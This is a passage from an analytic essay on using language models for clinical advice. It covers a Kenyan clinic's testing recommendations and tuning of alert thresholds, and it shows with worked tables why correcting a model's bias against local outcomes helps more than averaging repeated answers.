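| Condition | Patients who had it | Health workers' testing rate | With the model's advice | Doctors' testing rate |
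|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary infection | 4.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The advice sensibly reduced malaria testing, but only slightly. It also added about 24 anaemia tests among 449 patients, which found about one more case. Testing 24 patients at random would have found two or three. One case is too few to prove that the model chose badly, but there is no sign that it chose better than chance. A simple tally of a few months of laboratory results could have shown that half the clinic's patients did not need a malaria test.

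Penda's staff adapted the tool to local conditions by writing Kenyan guidelines and examples of what should trigger a red alert into its instructions. At first the model raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so staff made the standard more lenient. This resembles choosing a formula's cut-off, except that Penda based its choice on how officers reacted, not on patients' outcomes.

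Penda had also used a simpler kind of mechanical advice, adding decision trees for some common conditions to its record system in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, officers' compliance with guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other improvements at the same time probably contributed. Penda turned to a language model because the trees could not cover the wide variety of patients an officer sees in a day.

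When a hospital has enough records to train a statistical model, the relevant test is how that model and the language model perform on the same patients. In 2025 Brown and others reported that models trained on hospital records predicted patients' outcomes better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Both language models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how current ones would perform. But newer models also lack data on the hospital's patient outcomes unless someone supplies it.

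### Averaging the answers or correcting them

Because a language model's answers vary, a clinic can average several of them. As with the underwriters' quotes, this leaves any bias they share. Suppose a model overestimates patients' risk of relapse by ten points on average, and its answers vary by six points from one run to the next. If the clinic has recorded enough past cases to discover the ten points, it can simply subtract them. Here is the average squared error, measured against each patient's true risk:

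| Method | Bias² | Noise² | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 | 36 | 136 |
| Average of nine answers | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| One answer, minus ten points | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Average of nine, minus ten points | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Asking the model nine times helps much less than correcting its bias with local outcomes. Repeated asking would help relatively more if the model had little bias and a lot of noise. It doesn't reduce variation from the wording of the notes unless someone rewords them each time.

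Wu and colleagues found that having several AI agents work together improved the plans of general-purpose models. The agents may have cancelled out one another's random errors or filled in one another's omissions, which were the main problem in that study.

One could also fit a formula to the language model's judgments, as Goldberg did with his clinicians. Changes in wording would not affect the formula, but only if something else first turned the notes into coded facts. Sawyer's method of trait ratings is more promising because it doesn't need that separate step. The language model rates specific features of the case, and a formula fitted to outcomes combines the ratings.

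The psychiatric study gives some idea of how good those ratings might be. Working from transcripts, GPT-5.1 rated symptoms with an accuracy of 0.72, about the average for 108 clinicians, most still in training, who had video and sound. GPT-5.1 and the clinicians made partly different errors, and averaging two sets of ratings helps most when their errors differ. In a simulation, letting GPT-5.1 settle disagreements produced more accurate ratings than settling them at random.
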